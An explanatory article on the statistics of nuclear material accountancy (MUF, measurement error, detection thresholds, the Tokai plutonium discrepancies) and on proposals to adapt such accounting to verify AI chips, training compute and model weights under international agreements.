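# Nuclear safeguards statistics and the verification of AI chips, training compute and model weights

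## Material accountancy and why it is proposed for AI

Material accountancy is a method of checking that all the nuclear material declared at a site is still there. A plant's operator measures the uranium or plutonium that enters and leaves, calculates how much should remain, and periodically measures what is there. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) then check the figures and judge whether measurement error can explain any difference between the calculated and measured amounts. Since 2023, several researchers have proposed applying all or part of this method to artificial intelligence, to keep track of specialized processors, the computing they perform, or the files that store trained AI models.

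### What the IAEA verifies

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, the technical means by which the IAEA verifies this promise. The IAEA's safeguards glossary (2022) lists three objectives in these states: to detect diversion of declared material, undeclared production or processing at declared plants, and undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. Diversion includes removing material for unknown purposes as well as for weapons, so inspectors can establish it without showing that anyone is building a bomb.

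The agency offers credible assurance but acknowledges that it cannot offer certainty. It also relies on the risk of early detection to deter states from diverting nuclear material, though it concedes that nobody can reliably quantify this effect.

These obligations do not apply to the five states that the treaty recognizes as nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They have voluntary agreements instead, under which the IAEA picks facilities to inspect from a list that the state supplies. This matters for AI because the United States and China, which any serious AI agreement would have to bind, are both exempt. A full accounting system for AI would require more of both than the treaty does. Several arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, to which China was not a party, are a closer precedent for the United States. *Nuclear Arms Control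 Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) recounts how the two sides declared the numbers, types and locations of their treaty-limited weapons and inspected each other's sites.

### Declarations, books and inspections

A plant's operator keeps its accounts, measures every transfer of nuclear material and takes inventory. A national or regional authority collects the operator's figures, reports them to the IAEA, runs its own checks and arranges access for inspectors. The IAEA compares the plant's records with the state's reports, and then its inspectors count items, weigh containers, take samples for laboratory analysis and check seals. Seals and cameras supplement the accounts by showing whether anyone has opened a container or moved something between visits.

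In nuclear safeguards, the state is the declaring party and the IAEA is the verifier, which examines the state's declarations. In an AI agreement, the declaring party could be a state or a company. Nobody has yet settled who the verifier would be.

A material balance area is the bounded place for which an operator keeps one set of books, and it may be a whole plant or part of one. The operator must be able to determine the quantity in every transfer across the boundary and, when necessary, the stock inside it. Within those limits, the agency relates the size of an area to how accurately it can draw up the balance, and looks for places where walls and seals make it harder for material to move unmeasured. A state may also ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets, so that the accounts can treat the step as a closed box with measured inputs and outputs. AI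 companies guard their methods at least as closely as fuel makers do, so they have an obvious reason to want a similar arrangement.

The operator takes a physical inventory to determine how much material is actually on hand, and the time between two such inventories is called a material balance period. At the end of the period, the operator subtracts the physical inventory from the book inventory. The difference is the material unaccounted for, or MUF. The physical inventory then becomes the opening stock of the next period.

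How to read the MUF depends on the form of the material. Inspectors can identify and count the fuel assemblies in a power reactor, a method called item accountancy. The MUF there should be zero, and any other figure points to a problem, perhaps only a clerical one, that has to be explained. A plant that makes or reprocesses fuel handles powders, liquids and gases, which have to be measured, and this is called bulk accountancy. Two honest measurements of the same material can differ. In an example from the IAEA, one plant ships uranium oxide as 100 kg and the recipient measures 95 kg. The agency therefore expects a nonzero MUF at a bulk plant, and sometimes a negative one, which means an apparent gain of material. A missing kilogram of powder may be only measurement error, and inspectors need statistics to distinguish such error from a real loss.

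Material accounts cover only what someone has entered in them. Safeguards practice therefore separates correctness, whether what a state declared is true, from completeness, whether it declared everything. The IAEA's system for non-nuclear states at first concentrated on declared facilities and, according to Baker, repeatedly failed to find undeclared ones; Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections. In 1993 the agency began a programme to strengthen its checks on completeness. This led in 1997 to a model for an additional protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the agency more information and wider access. Baker found no known major failure of the strengthened system, but there have been only a few known attempts at serious violation.

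### Chips, operations and weights

An AI chip is a data-center processor specialized for training and running AI models. It performs very large numbers of simple calculations in parallel, which are counted in FLOPs. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers whose decimal point can shift.

A training run is the process that produces a model. Software repeatedly feeds the model data, measures its errors and adjusts its internal numbers until performance is good enough or the budget runs out. For a large model, this occupies thousands of chips for months. Utilization is the share of a chip's peak operations that a workload achieves. If 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, run for 100 days at 40 percent utilization, they perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total.

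The final adjusted numbers are the model weights, which make up the trained model and are stored in a file. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with access to the file can copy it without changing the original.

Proposals for verifying AI often focus on chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief by independent scientists, gives five reasons for starting with computing power. The amount that frontier models need had roughly doubled every six months for a decade. It occupies large buildings, which makes it detectable. It is physical, so suppliers can withhold it, which they cannot easily do with data or algorithms already in circulation. It can also be counted. Finally, few firms can provide it, and one of them, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, makes roughly 90 percent of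 the most advanced AI chips. A verifier could therefore, in principle, begin its records with the chips leaving a handful of factories.

War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that data centers and their power supplies are visible infrastructure, and treats a limit on training compute as the most straightforward to verify. However, a satellite image of a data center reveals little about the computing done inside, and the board's own brief warns that smugglers could divert chips before installation and that developers could rent capacity in another country. Having few producers makes it easier to set up accounts of the chips, but does not keep those accounts accurate after the chips ship.

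### Who proposed the transfer

Four works make most of the argument. Baker looked to nuclear arms control for evidence that states could verify rules on training models that need industrial quantities of specialized chips. Yonadav Shavit, in work from the same year that Baker calls closely related, described a technical approach to verifying such rules with mechanisms on the chips themselves. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, wanted a verifier to establish that permitted activities account for all large-scale use of AI chips, an approach they call compute accounting. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI counterparts to 24 IAEA tools and proposed that data centers list their hardware for a verifier much as nuclear plants list their material.

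Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, have since built on the idea in a draft international agreement. It would cap the FLOP used in training and track AI chips to help verify the cap.

Baker and colleagues explicitly adapted their scheme from an IAEA framework and kept its division between declared and undeclared activity. The verifier checks that declared computing followed the rules, and separately that no undeclared computing took place in known or hidden data centers. The scheme also leaves enforcement to others, as the IAEA does when it refers apparent violations to states, chiefly through the UN Security Council.

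Baker compares nuclear and AI verification because both involve companies as well as governments, secrets that an inspection might expose, adversaries with ample resources, and national stocks of goods with civilian and military uses. But Baker thought that states in 2023 treated AI security as a fairly low priority and would accept less cost and intrusion to verify it.

Krawec argues that critics who dismiss an "IAEA for AI" as unworkable are usually thinking of the whole institution, and that particular tools may transfer even if the institution does not. This is reasonable for some tools, such as a database of public information, which a few researchers could set up themselves. The argument is weaker for accountancy, which requires a hardware inventory. Krawec rates the inventory's feasibility as low for now because it needs a central body with the power to demand reports.

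### No agreement yet requires it

As of early December 2026, no international agreement appears to oblige any state to account for its AI chips, training compute or model weights. A summit in Beijing in May 2026 led to plans for official US-China talks on AI safety, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists verification among the concerns that could undermine those talks. In September the two presidents met in Washington and agreed on a channel for handling AI-related incidents, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs.

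Trump and Xi met again in November, in Shenzhen. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety just after Washington had tightened its restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China. They also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither government had explained how this would work.

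The separate San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 deals more directly with hardware. The United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom, signed it to combat unauthorized transfer or misuse of sensitive technology, as Combs reported in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026). It provides for five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*. China is not a signatory, and a pact among suppliers to protect their goods falls short of an agreement among rivals to disclose their records.

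*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by American, Chinese and European researchers, concludes that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and that mutually acceptable arrangements still need research and testing.

### Four assumptions

Material accountancy works for uranium and plutonium because they at least roughly meet four conditions. None of these conditions clearly holds for chips, compute and weights together.

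1. The thing is conserved. Plutonium does not multiply in a storeroom or disappear from one. Where its quantity does change, through production in a reactor or through radioactive decay, physicists can calculate the change and the operator enters it in the books.
2. Inspectors can measure it with known error. An estimate of how far the measurements may be off is what allows them to say that a gap is too large to be chance.
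3. Experts can name a dangerous amount. For plutonium the IAEA uses 8 kg, its "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which it cannot rule out a bomb. Without some such figure nobody can say how small a loss the accounts have to reveal.
4. The declaring party has declared all of it. A balance can come out perfectly at every known plant while a second, secret plant runs elsewhere.

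## The material balance and how measurement errors add up

An operator closes the books on a material balance area with one line of arithmetic:

MUF = beginning inventory + receipts − shipments − ending inventory

The first three terms make up the book inventory, and the last is the physical inventory. Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 280 kg and ends with 518 kg. The book inventory is therefore 520 kg, and the MUF is 2 kg, an apparent loss.

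At a bulk plant, no term in the material balance is exact, so the result is almost never zero. *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)*, a summary by the Japanese citizens' group CNIC, lists an apparent loss of 1.0 kg of plutonium in reprocessing that year and an apparent gain of 11.8 kg in fuel fabrication. A fuel fabrication plant does not make plutonium, so the gain must have come from the measurements or the bookkeeping.

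Measurement error is one of several causes of MUF. Powder sticks in the cracks, corners and pores of process equipment, and *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?* (Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman, 2014) names this residue, known as holdup, as a frequent cause. It can build up for years until workers take the equipment apart and clean it. *Essential Statistical Concepts* (Croft and Burr, 2021) adds accidental losses, process changes, theft and unrecognized biases. It also warns that a MUF within the expected error does not rule out a loss, even when the MUF is negative. If someone steals 3 kg in a year when measurement errors produce an apparent gain of 4 kg, the books show a gain of 1 kg.

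The statistics below cover only measurement error. They give σMUF, the standard deviation of MUF that measurement error would produce if no material were missing. Inspectors set their alarm thresholds as multiples of σMUF.

### Random and systematic error

To find out how much plutonium a tank holds, an operator measures the volume or weight of the contents, takes a sample and analyzes it for plutonium. A statistical manual from the IAEA (1982) assigns a separate error to each of these operations. It also distinguishes errors from mistakes, such as reading 41 kg on a scale and writing down 14 kg. The error statistics assume that the data contain no mistakes.

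Safeguards analysts usually describe the combined error with a multiplicative model:

measured value = true value × (1 + r + s)

Here r is the random error and s the systematic error, both as fractions of the true value. They are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviations δr and δs, respectively. The model is multiplicative because an instrument's error in grams tends to be larger for a large can of material than for a small one.

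The error r takes a new value at every measurement, while s keeps the same value until someone recalibrates the instrument, according to *MAPIT User's Guide* (Shoman, 2024), the manual for safeguards software from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. For example, a scale that reads 0.5 percent high adds 0.2 kg to the recorded weight of every 40 kg batch until it is recalibrated.

Calibration is a common source of systematic error. The operator measures reference materials of known content and fits a formula that converts the instrument's response into kilograms. Any inaccuracy in that formula affects every result until the next calibration, as Croft and Burr explain. If the operator reuses the same reference materials, part of the error remains after recalibration. Measuring a batch ten times with the same instrument does not reveal the bias, because it is the same each time.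 When analysts discover a bias through a second method or another laboratory, they correct for it. The s in the model stands for what remains after correction, so analysts know only a range for its size and do not know its direction.

### Deriving σMUF

Take the receipts first. Suppose n batches arrive, each with m kg of plutonium, so that the true total is X = n × m. Adding up the measured values gives:

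measured total = nm + m(r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) + nms

The middle part contains n separate random errors. Some are positive and some negative, so they partly cancel. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, adds up over independent errors, and for this part it comes to n × m² × δr². In the last part a single value of s multiplies the whole total, so nothing cancels and the variance is n² × m² × δs². Bonner, Burr and colleagues (2017), in *Comprehensive Uncertainty Quantification in Nuclear Safeguards*, give the same rule for a sum of n measurements with errors in kilograms. In terms of the total:

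variance of receipts = X² × (δr²/n + δs²)

Measuring four times as many batches of the same size doubles the random error in the total and quadruples the systematic error. As batches accumulate, random error therefore shrinks as a share of the total, while systematic error remains a constant share.

Published formulas can leave out the reduction in random error that comes from repeated measurements. Sandia National Laboratories' *MUF and SigmaMUF* treats all the material that passes one point during a balance period as a single measurement, so its formula does not divide by the number of measurements, n. It notes that users need to allow for repeated measurements themselves. Using the formula unadjusted for a year of batches would greatly overstate the random error.

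The variance of shipments, whose true total is Y, has the same form. Although the balance subtracts shipments, their variance adds to that of receipts, because the difference between two uncertain numbers includes the uncertainty of both.

Inventories need different treatment because the operator often measures the opening and closing stock with the same instrument, so the same s affects both. A scale that reads 1 percent high shows 505 kg for an opening stock of 500 kg. If the closing stock is also 500 kg, the scale shows 505 kg again and the bias cancels. If the closing stock is 300 kg, the scale shows 303 kg, and the measured drop is 202 kg instead of 200 kg, an error of only 1 percent of the change.

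Statisticians express this through the covariance, a measure of how far two errors move together. For an opening inventory B and a closing inventory E, each treated as one measurement:

variance of (B − E) = B²(δr² + δs²) + E²(δr² + δs²) − 2BEδs²

The last term is the covariance correction. Collecting terms gives a simpler form:

variance of (B − E) = (B² + E²)δr² + (B − E)²δs²

With 500 kg at both ends and 1 percent for each kind of error, the standard deviation is 10 kg if the covariance is left out and 7.1 kg, all from random error, if it is included. The correction is valid only if nobody recalibrates the instrument between the two inventories. If a container stays sealed for the whole period, the operator can enter the same measured value at both ends, and the container adds no error to the balance.

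Putting the terms together:

σMUF² = X²(δr²/n + δs²) + Y²(δr²/n + δs²) + (B² + E²)δr² + (B − E)²δs²

Each term uses the δr and δs of the instrument that measured it. The formula is for receipts and shipments measured by different instruments, so it has no covariance between them. If one instrument measured both, its bias would almost cancel, as it does for inventories. A reprocessing plant, which dissolves spent reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium, can rarely use one instrument for both. Its input is a highly radioactive solution with about a hundred times as much uranium as plutonium by weight, and its output is purified plutonium. The two usually require different methods, each with its own bias.

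### A plant that handles 8,000 kg a year

A hypothetical plant receives 8,000 kg of plutonium a year in 200 batches of 40 kg and ships the same amount in 200 batches. Each batch measurement has a random error of 1 percent. Receipts and shipments also have independent systematic errors of 0.7 percent each, which stay constant during the year. The inventories are small enough to ignore.

A random error of 1 percent on a 40 kg batch is 0.4 kg. Over 200 batches it grows by a factor of √200, about 14, and reaches 5.7 kg. A systematic error of 0.7 percent on 8,000 kg is 56 kg. On each side of the material balance, the two combine as √(5.7² + 56²) = 56.3 kg, and both sides together give a σMUF of about 80 kg. That is 1 percent of the plutonium handled and ten times the IAEA's significant quantity of 8 kg.

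Random error contributes almost nothing to σMUF, even though it is larger than the instruments' systematic error (1 percent against 0.7 percent). Halving the random error would lower σMUF by only about 300 grams.

| Case | Random error, each side (kg) | Systematic error, each side (kg) | σMUF (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 5.7 | 56 | 79.6 |
| Random error halved | 2.8 | 56 | 79.3 |
| No random error | 0 | 56 | 79.2 |
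| Systematic error halved | 5.7 | 28 | 40.4 |

If the plant recalibrated every month and each calibration had an independent bias, the twelve biases would partly cancel over the year and σMUF would fall to about 24 kg. The benefit shrinks to the extent that the calibrations share reference materials, a tank or an analytical method, so an operator would have to show that the biases are independent before claiming the lower figure.

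The quantities in this example are realistic. Kuperman and colleagues quote Shirley Johnson, who led the IAEA's safeguards project for Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant. The plant is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 8,000 kg of plutonium, and Johnson calculated that a 1 percent uncertainty would amount to 80 kg.

The same arithmetic applies to any total a verifier adds up from many estimates. If a verifier assumes the wrong utilization for a type of AI chip, the mistake affects every chip of that type, so it does not average out in a larger data center.

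### The IAEA's target values

All of this depends on knowing δr and δs. The main reference for them is the IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022). For each method and material, it lists the random and systematic uncertainty that a typical plant laboratory or an inspector should achieve on a single measurement under normal working conditions. A laboratory could achieve lower uncertainties in ideal conditions. The values are goals, so a plant that misses them breaks no rule. A European research association drew up the first such list in 1979, and the IAEA has issued its own since 1993.

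The IAEA derives the values from a database of more than 30 years of paired measurements, in which an operator and an inspector each measured the same item. Subtracting one result from the other cancels out the true amount, which neither of them knows. The scatter of the differences within one inspection reflects random error, and shifts in their average from one inspection to the next reflect systematic error.

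Analysts must then divide the random error between the two parties. Bonner and colleagues describe the standard technique, which Frank Grubbs developed. Items differ in content, so both parties' readings rise and fall together, and the covariance between the two sets of readings estimates the variance of the true contents. Subtracting this covariance from the variance of the inspector's readings leaves the variance of the inspector's random error, and the same step works for the operator. The technique assumes honest reporting, so analysts should not apply it where they see signs of falsification.

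Groups of outside experts from laboratories, plants and national authorities review the first estimates and agree on final values. Where the database has too little data, the experts propose provisional figures based on technical knowledge. During the 2010 revision, some participants objected to listing random and systematic error separately, because laboratories normally report one overall uncertainty. Safeguards evaluators replied that they could not calculate the uncertainty of a material balance without separate figures. The group kept both columns and added a third for the total.

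The targets vary enormously by method. All the figures below are percentages of the measured value, at one standard deviation.

| Measurement | Random | Systematic |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on an electronic balance, up to 20 kg | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Volume in the input tank of a new, large plant | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Volume in the input tank of an older plant | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Sampling of dissolved spent fuel | 0.3 | 0.2 |
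| Plutonium by isotope dilution mass spectrometry, in a shielded cell | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Plutonium in dissolved spent fuel by X-ray (hybrid K-edge) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Can of plutonium oxide by neutron counting | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Plutonium oxide in a glove box or waste drum by neutron counting | 10 | 5 |
| Sampling of high-level liquid waste | 5 | 5 |
| Plutonium in dilute waste solution by alpha spectrometry | 7 | 7 |

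In isotope dilution, a laboratory mixes a known quantity of a particular isotope into the sample and calculates the plutonium content from the resulting isotope ratio. This method is precise but slow. Neutron counters measure a container without opening it and are much faster, but their errors are several times larger. Weighing errors are rarely a problem. Percentage errors are large for waste and for residue in equipment, where the material is uneven and other substances interfere with the measurement.

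These targets are tighter than the 0.7 percent in the example. Suppose the 8,000 kg plant measures its input in a new tank and analyzes it by isotope dilution, then weighs its output as oxide and analyzes that by titration, a chemical method with a target of 0.15 percent for each kind of error. The systematic errors of volume, density, sampling and analysis combine to about 0.3 percent on the input. The combined systematic error on the output is about 0.15 percent, leaving out the error of sampling the oxide, for which the IAEA has not yet defined a systematic value. If those biases lasted all year, σMUF would be about 27 kg.

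That is a best case, since it ignores material still in the process and material that leaves as waste. The IAEA's 1970s standard for a whole reprocessing plant is 1 percent of throughput, which gives the 80 kg in the example. The agency says its standards from that period reflect what plants could do several decades ago. A modern plant's σMUF is probably between 27 and 80 kg, and even 27 kg is more than three significant quantities.

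Paired data cannot reveal a bias that the operator and the inspector share, for instance from using the same reference material, because the bias disappears when analysts subtract one result from the other. σMUF is also an estimate, and often a rough one. Bonner and colleagues simulated five inspections with ten paired measurements in each, and found that the estimate of the operator's systematic error had a relative standard deviation of about 50 percent. If the true systematic error in the example were 50 percent larger than the assumed 0.7 percent, σMUF would be 119 kg. Pooling decades of data from many plants gives a better estimate of a method's error in general, but is less informative about a particular laboratory's performance.

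### The 206 kg shortfall at Tokai

On 28 January 2003, Japan's government disclosed that the Tokai reprocessing plant had failed to account for 206 kg of plutonium since it opened in 1977. The science ministry denied that anyone could have removed material illicitly, according to The Japan Times' *Plutonium extracted from spent fuel is 206 kg short* (2003). Kuperman and colleagues put the shortfall at about 25 significant quantities, or nearly 3 percent of the plutonium the plant was thought to have processed.

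The figure was a cumulative shipper-receiver difference, which compares two values for the same deliveries, and so differs from the plant's MUF. MEXT's *核燃料サイクル開発機構 東海再処理施設における計量管理の改善状況* (2003), the science ministry's account of the corrections, explains how it arose. The shippers were nuclear power stations, which cannot directly measure the plutonium in spent fuel, so they calculated it with a computer code that estimates how much plutonium forms as a reactor burns its uranium. Tokai, the receiver, measured the plutonium after dissolving the fuel. Up to September 2002, Tokai's measurements totalled 206 kg less than the stations' calculations.

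The plant had processed 1,003 tonnes of spent fuel by then, so the gap averaged about 0.2 kg per tonne. If the errors had been random, with a typical size of 0.2 kg on each tonne, they would mostly have cancelled and left a net difference of about 6.5 kg. A total of 206 kg means that the errors were consistently in the same direction for 25 years.

The ministry identified several causes of that kind. The code's estimates of how much plutonium the reactors had produced contained errors. Tokai had underestimated the plutonium that clung to the hulls, the chopped-up metal fuel tubes that the plant discards before the input measurement. Some plutonium had decayed while the fuel was in storage. The ministry also listed filters in the step that clarifies the dissolved fuel.

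On 1 April 2003 it published revised figures. It attributed 106 kg to high-level liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to the hulls, which left 59 kg. To explain the remainder, it cited the difficulty of estimating how much plutonium a reactor produces. The IAEA endorsed the findings, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003).

The agency had its own reasons to accept the explanation. Its inspectors had worked at Tokai since 1977, and in 1996 it had agreed with Japan to take random samples from the tanks of liquid waste. UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms* reported that the agency expected the corrected amounts to match its independent data. Its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, said the agency remained confident that nobody had diverted any material.

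Kuperman and colleagues were less satisfied. They found it unclear how Japan had arrived at such precise numbers, given how hard it is to measure plutonium in hulls and liquid waste and to know the mix of isotopes in spent fuel before reprocessing. The target values support their doubts about the waste. Even by the 2022 standards, the systematic errors of sampling high-level liquid waste and analyzing a dilute solution combine to nearly 9 percent. On 106 kg, that is about 9 kg, which is more than one significant quantity. Much of the waste also dated from years when methods were poorer.

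The decay figure is easier to defend. Physicists know precisely how fast each isotope decays, so the 29 kg is about as reliable as the estimate of how much short-lived plutonium the fuel originally contained. But that estimate has to come from a calculation of what happened in the reactor, and the ministry had already named such calculations as a source of error.

The explanation is plausible, and each cause on the ministry's list is a known weakness of reprocessing plants. But it was reconstructed after the event, and it attributes 59 kg, more than seven significant quantities, mainly to the presumed error of a computer code. The IAEA could not have used the accounts alone to distinguish a faulty code from a slow theft of the same size, so its confidence also had to depend on its inspections.

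## How large a discrepancy must be before it counts as evidence

Before inspectors see the MUF, they have to decide how large a value they will accept. Lowering this threshold catches more real losses but also causes more false alarms at honest plants. Inspectors choose the threshold using a hypothesis test, which compares two possibilities. In the first, nothing is missing, and MUF varies around zero with a standard deviation of σMUF (σ for short). In the second, someone has removed M kilograms, and MUF varies around M with the same standard deviation.

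In both cases analysts treat MUF as normally distributed (a bell curve). Burr, Bonner and colleagues justify this in *An Overview of Statistical Methods used in Nuclear Safeguards* by the large number of measurements in a balance, since the sum of many errors tends toward a normal distribution. The justification is weaker at a plant like the hypothetical one that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, where two shared biases produce almost all of σ. Treating MUF as normal there requires assuming that the biases themselves are normally distributed.

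### From a false alarm rate to a detectable loss

Call the threshold T. The false alarm probability is the chance that MUF exceeds T when nothing is missing:

false alarm probability = 1 − Φ(T/σ)

Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean zero and standard deviation one falls below z. Since Φ(1.645) = 0.95, a false alarm probability of 5 percent puts the threshold at 1.645σ. If M kilograms are missing, the whole curve shifts up by M, and the chance of exceeding the same threshold becomes:

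detection probability = Φ(M/σ − 1.645)

Avenhaus, Gupta and Singh (1972) used this relationship in *Safeguards Statements Based on Relevant Components of Material Unaccounted For (MUF)*, a paper for an IAEA working group. They tested only for losses, reasoning that a safeguards authority cares about a MUF that is too large and not about an apparent gain.

For a detection probability of 95 percent, the expression in brackets must also equal 1.645, so M must be 3.29σ. Half of that distance guards against measurement error setting off a false alarm, and the other half against an opposite error hiding a real loss. With a σ of 80 kg, an apparent loss of 132 kg triggers the alarm, but a real loss must reach 263 kg for inspectors to have a 95 percent chance of detecting it.

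The table gives the detection probability for several losses. A σ of 80 kg corresponds to the IAEA's old standard of 1 percent of throughput, and 27 kg is roughly the best that the agency's current measurement targets would allow at a plant of this size.

| Plutonium removed (kg) | σ = 80 kg, 5% false alarms | σ = 80 kg, 1% false alarms | σ = 27 kg, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1% | 5% |
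| 8 | 6% | 1.3% | 9% |
| 40 | 13% | 3% | 44% |
| 80 | 26% | 9% | 91% |
| 160 | 64% | 37% | over 99% |
| 263 | 95% | 83% | over 99% |

At the older standard, the theft of 8 kg of plutonium, enough for a bomb, raises the chance of an alarm that year from 5 percent to 6. An alarm is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely with the theft as without it, and should hardly change an inspector's estimate of whether a theft occurred. The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence, since its probability is 95 percent without the theft and 94 percent with it. A loss of 263 kg, by contrast, makes an alarm 19 times as likely as when nothing is missing.

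In practice, inspectors set stricter thresholds than 1.645σ. The IAEA's glossary gives 1 percent as a typical false alarm probability, or a threshold of 2.33σ in a one-sided test, and Burr and colleagues put the usual range at 2σ to 3σ. Lowering the false alarm probability from 5 to 1 percent has little effect on the detection of very large losses. The loss that inspectors would detect 95 percent of the time rises by about a fifth, from 263 to 318 kg. But the effect is much greater for mid-sized losses, where the chance of detecting the removal of 80 kg, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's reckoning, falls from 26 to 9 percent.

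### Where the 8 kg comes from

Someone must decide which losses inspectors ought to detect, because the test shows only which ones they could. The IAEA sets this standard with the significant quantity, and an AI agreement would need a counterpart. The significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg. For uranium, the agency counts only uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a bomb. The significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235 in high enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235, and 75 kg in low enriched uranium. The figure for low enriched uranium is larger because a bomb maker would have to enrich the material further and would lose some of the uranium-235 in the process.

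According to the IAEA, these amounts allow for unavoidable losses when a bomb maker converts and machines the material, so they are not the same as critical masses. A critical mass is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction, and it depends on the design. In *International Safeguards for Reprocessing Can Be Effective* (American Physical Society, July 1990), James Lovett, who had coordinated the IAEA's research on safeguards for reprocessing, wrote that the 8 kg goal for plutonium, adopted in the late 1970s, assumed a bare critical mass. If the designer surrounds the plutonium with a material that reflects escaping neutrons back into it, 2 or 3 kg might be enough.

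That is the main argument that the significant quantity is too large. Lovett also said it might be too small for a simple device, because the calculation ignores the unhelpful isotopes in power-reactor plutonium, some of which dilute the material or release neutrons at the wrong moment. But a verifier has to plan for a competent designer as well as a crude one, so the lower figure deserves more weight.

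The choice between 8 kg and 2.5 kg matters more at some plants than at others. When σ is 80 kg, the detection probability is about 6 percent for a loss of 8 kg and 5 percent for 2.5 kg, both too low to be useful. At a small plant that handles 240 kg of plutonium a year with the same 1 percent uncertainty, σ is 2.4 kg. Inspectors there would detect a loss of 8 kg about 95 percent of the time but 2.5 kg only about 27 percent of the time, so the plant would pass or fail depending on which amount the agency had chosen.

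### Detection goals and the accountancy verification goal

In 1975 the IAEA set up a group of outside experts, the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation. The group's guidelines, as Kuperman and colleagues recount, set a detection probability of 90 to 95 percent with a false alarm rate below 5 percent. Detecting a loss of 8 kg of plutonium to that standard requires a σ of no more than 2.4 to 2.7 kg, or about 0.03 percent of throughput for a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year. The IAEA's 2022 target for weighing a container is 0.02 percent for each kind of error, and the chemical analysis that has to follow is several times less accurate, so no plant of that size could meet the guidelines with one balance a year.

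The agency acknowledged this and adopted a weaker standard, the accountancy verification goal. The fullest account is by Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* The goal rested on a quantity called E, the smallest loss that accountancy could be expected to detect:

E = 3.29 × δ × A

Here δ is the relative uncertainty of the plant's measurements and A is the plutonium that passes through between physical inventories. The formula is the 3.29σ rule with σ equal to δ times A. For the Rokkasho plant, Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated an E of 246 kg at 1 percent uncertainty, which is more than 30 significant quantities. That result implies a σ of about 75 kg, so Miller must have assumed slightly less plutonium in the fuel than the 8,000 kg that others use.

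With a σ of 75 kg, an apparent loss of 123 kg is enough to set off the alarm, and a true loss of 246 kg would set it off 95 times in 100. Lyman describes 246 kg as the amount a diversion would have to exceed before anyone could conclude with 95 percent certainty that it had happened, which confuses this true loss with the alarm threshold.

The 8 kg figure starts from what a bomb requires, whereas E starts from what instruments can measure, so a plant with worse instruments gets an easier goal. Lovett reported that the agency still based E on late-1960s estimates of measurement capabilities. In the mid-1980s the IAEA had declined to update it, reasoning that a tighter goal would penalize operators who adopted good measurement procedures. Lovett estimated that conventional accountancy could achieve about 0.3 percent, which would lower the goal from 250 kg to 75 kg. That is fairly close to the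 89 kg given by 3.29σ with the table's σ of 27 kg.

The accountancy verification goal seems to have been dropped soon afterwards, which did not change σ. Lyman found no mention of the goal in the agency's revised inspection criteria of 1991 or in its 2001 glossary. Some observers saw its disappearance as a tightening of standards, but Lyman thought it could equally be a way to conceal how poorly accountancy performed.

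### The 69 kg at Tokai's fuel plant

The Plutonium Fuel Production Facility is at Tokai, like the reprocessing plant with the 206 kg shortfall, but it makes mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides. Soon after it opened in 1988, its operators noticed plutonium powder collecting in the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which workers handle the material. PNC, the company that ran the plant, worked with Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States on a system that measured this residue without taking the gloveboxes apart. The system's measurements had an overall uncertainty of roughly 15 percent.

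The gap in the plant's books had reached about 69 kg by 1994. Residue was the obvious explanation, but inspectors needed to know whether it accounted for the whole gap. According to Kuperman and colleagues, even if all 69 kg were residue, the measurements could not rule out with 95 percent confidence that someone had diverted at least one significant quantity.

Fifteen percent of 69 kg is about 10 kg. If that is one standard deviation, inspectors who measured exactly 69 kg of residue could not rule out, at 95 percent confidence, that up to 17 kg was missing. If it is two standard deviations, the limit is 8.5 kg, slightly above the significant quantity.

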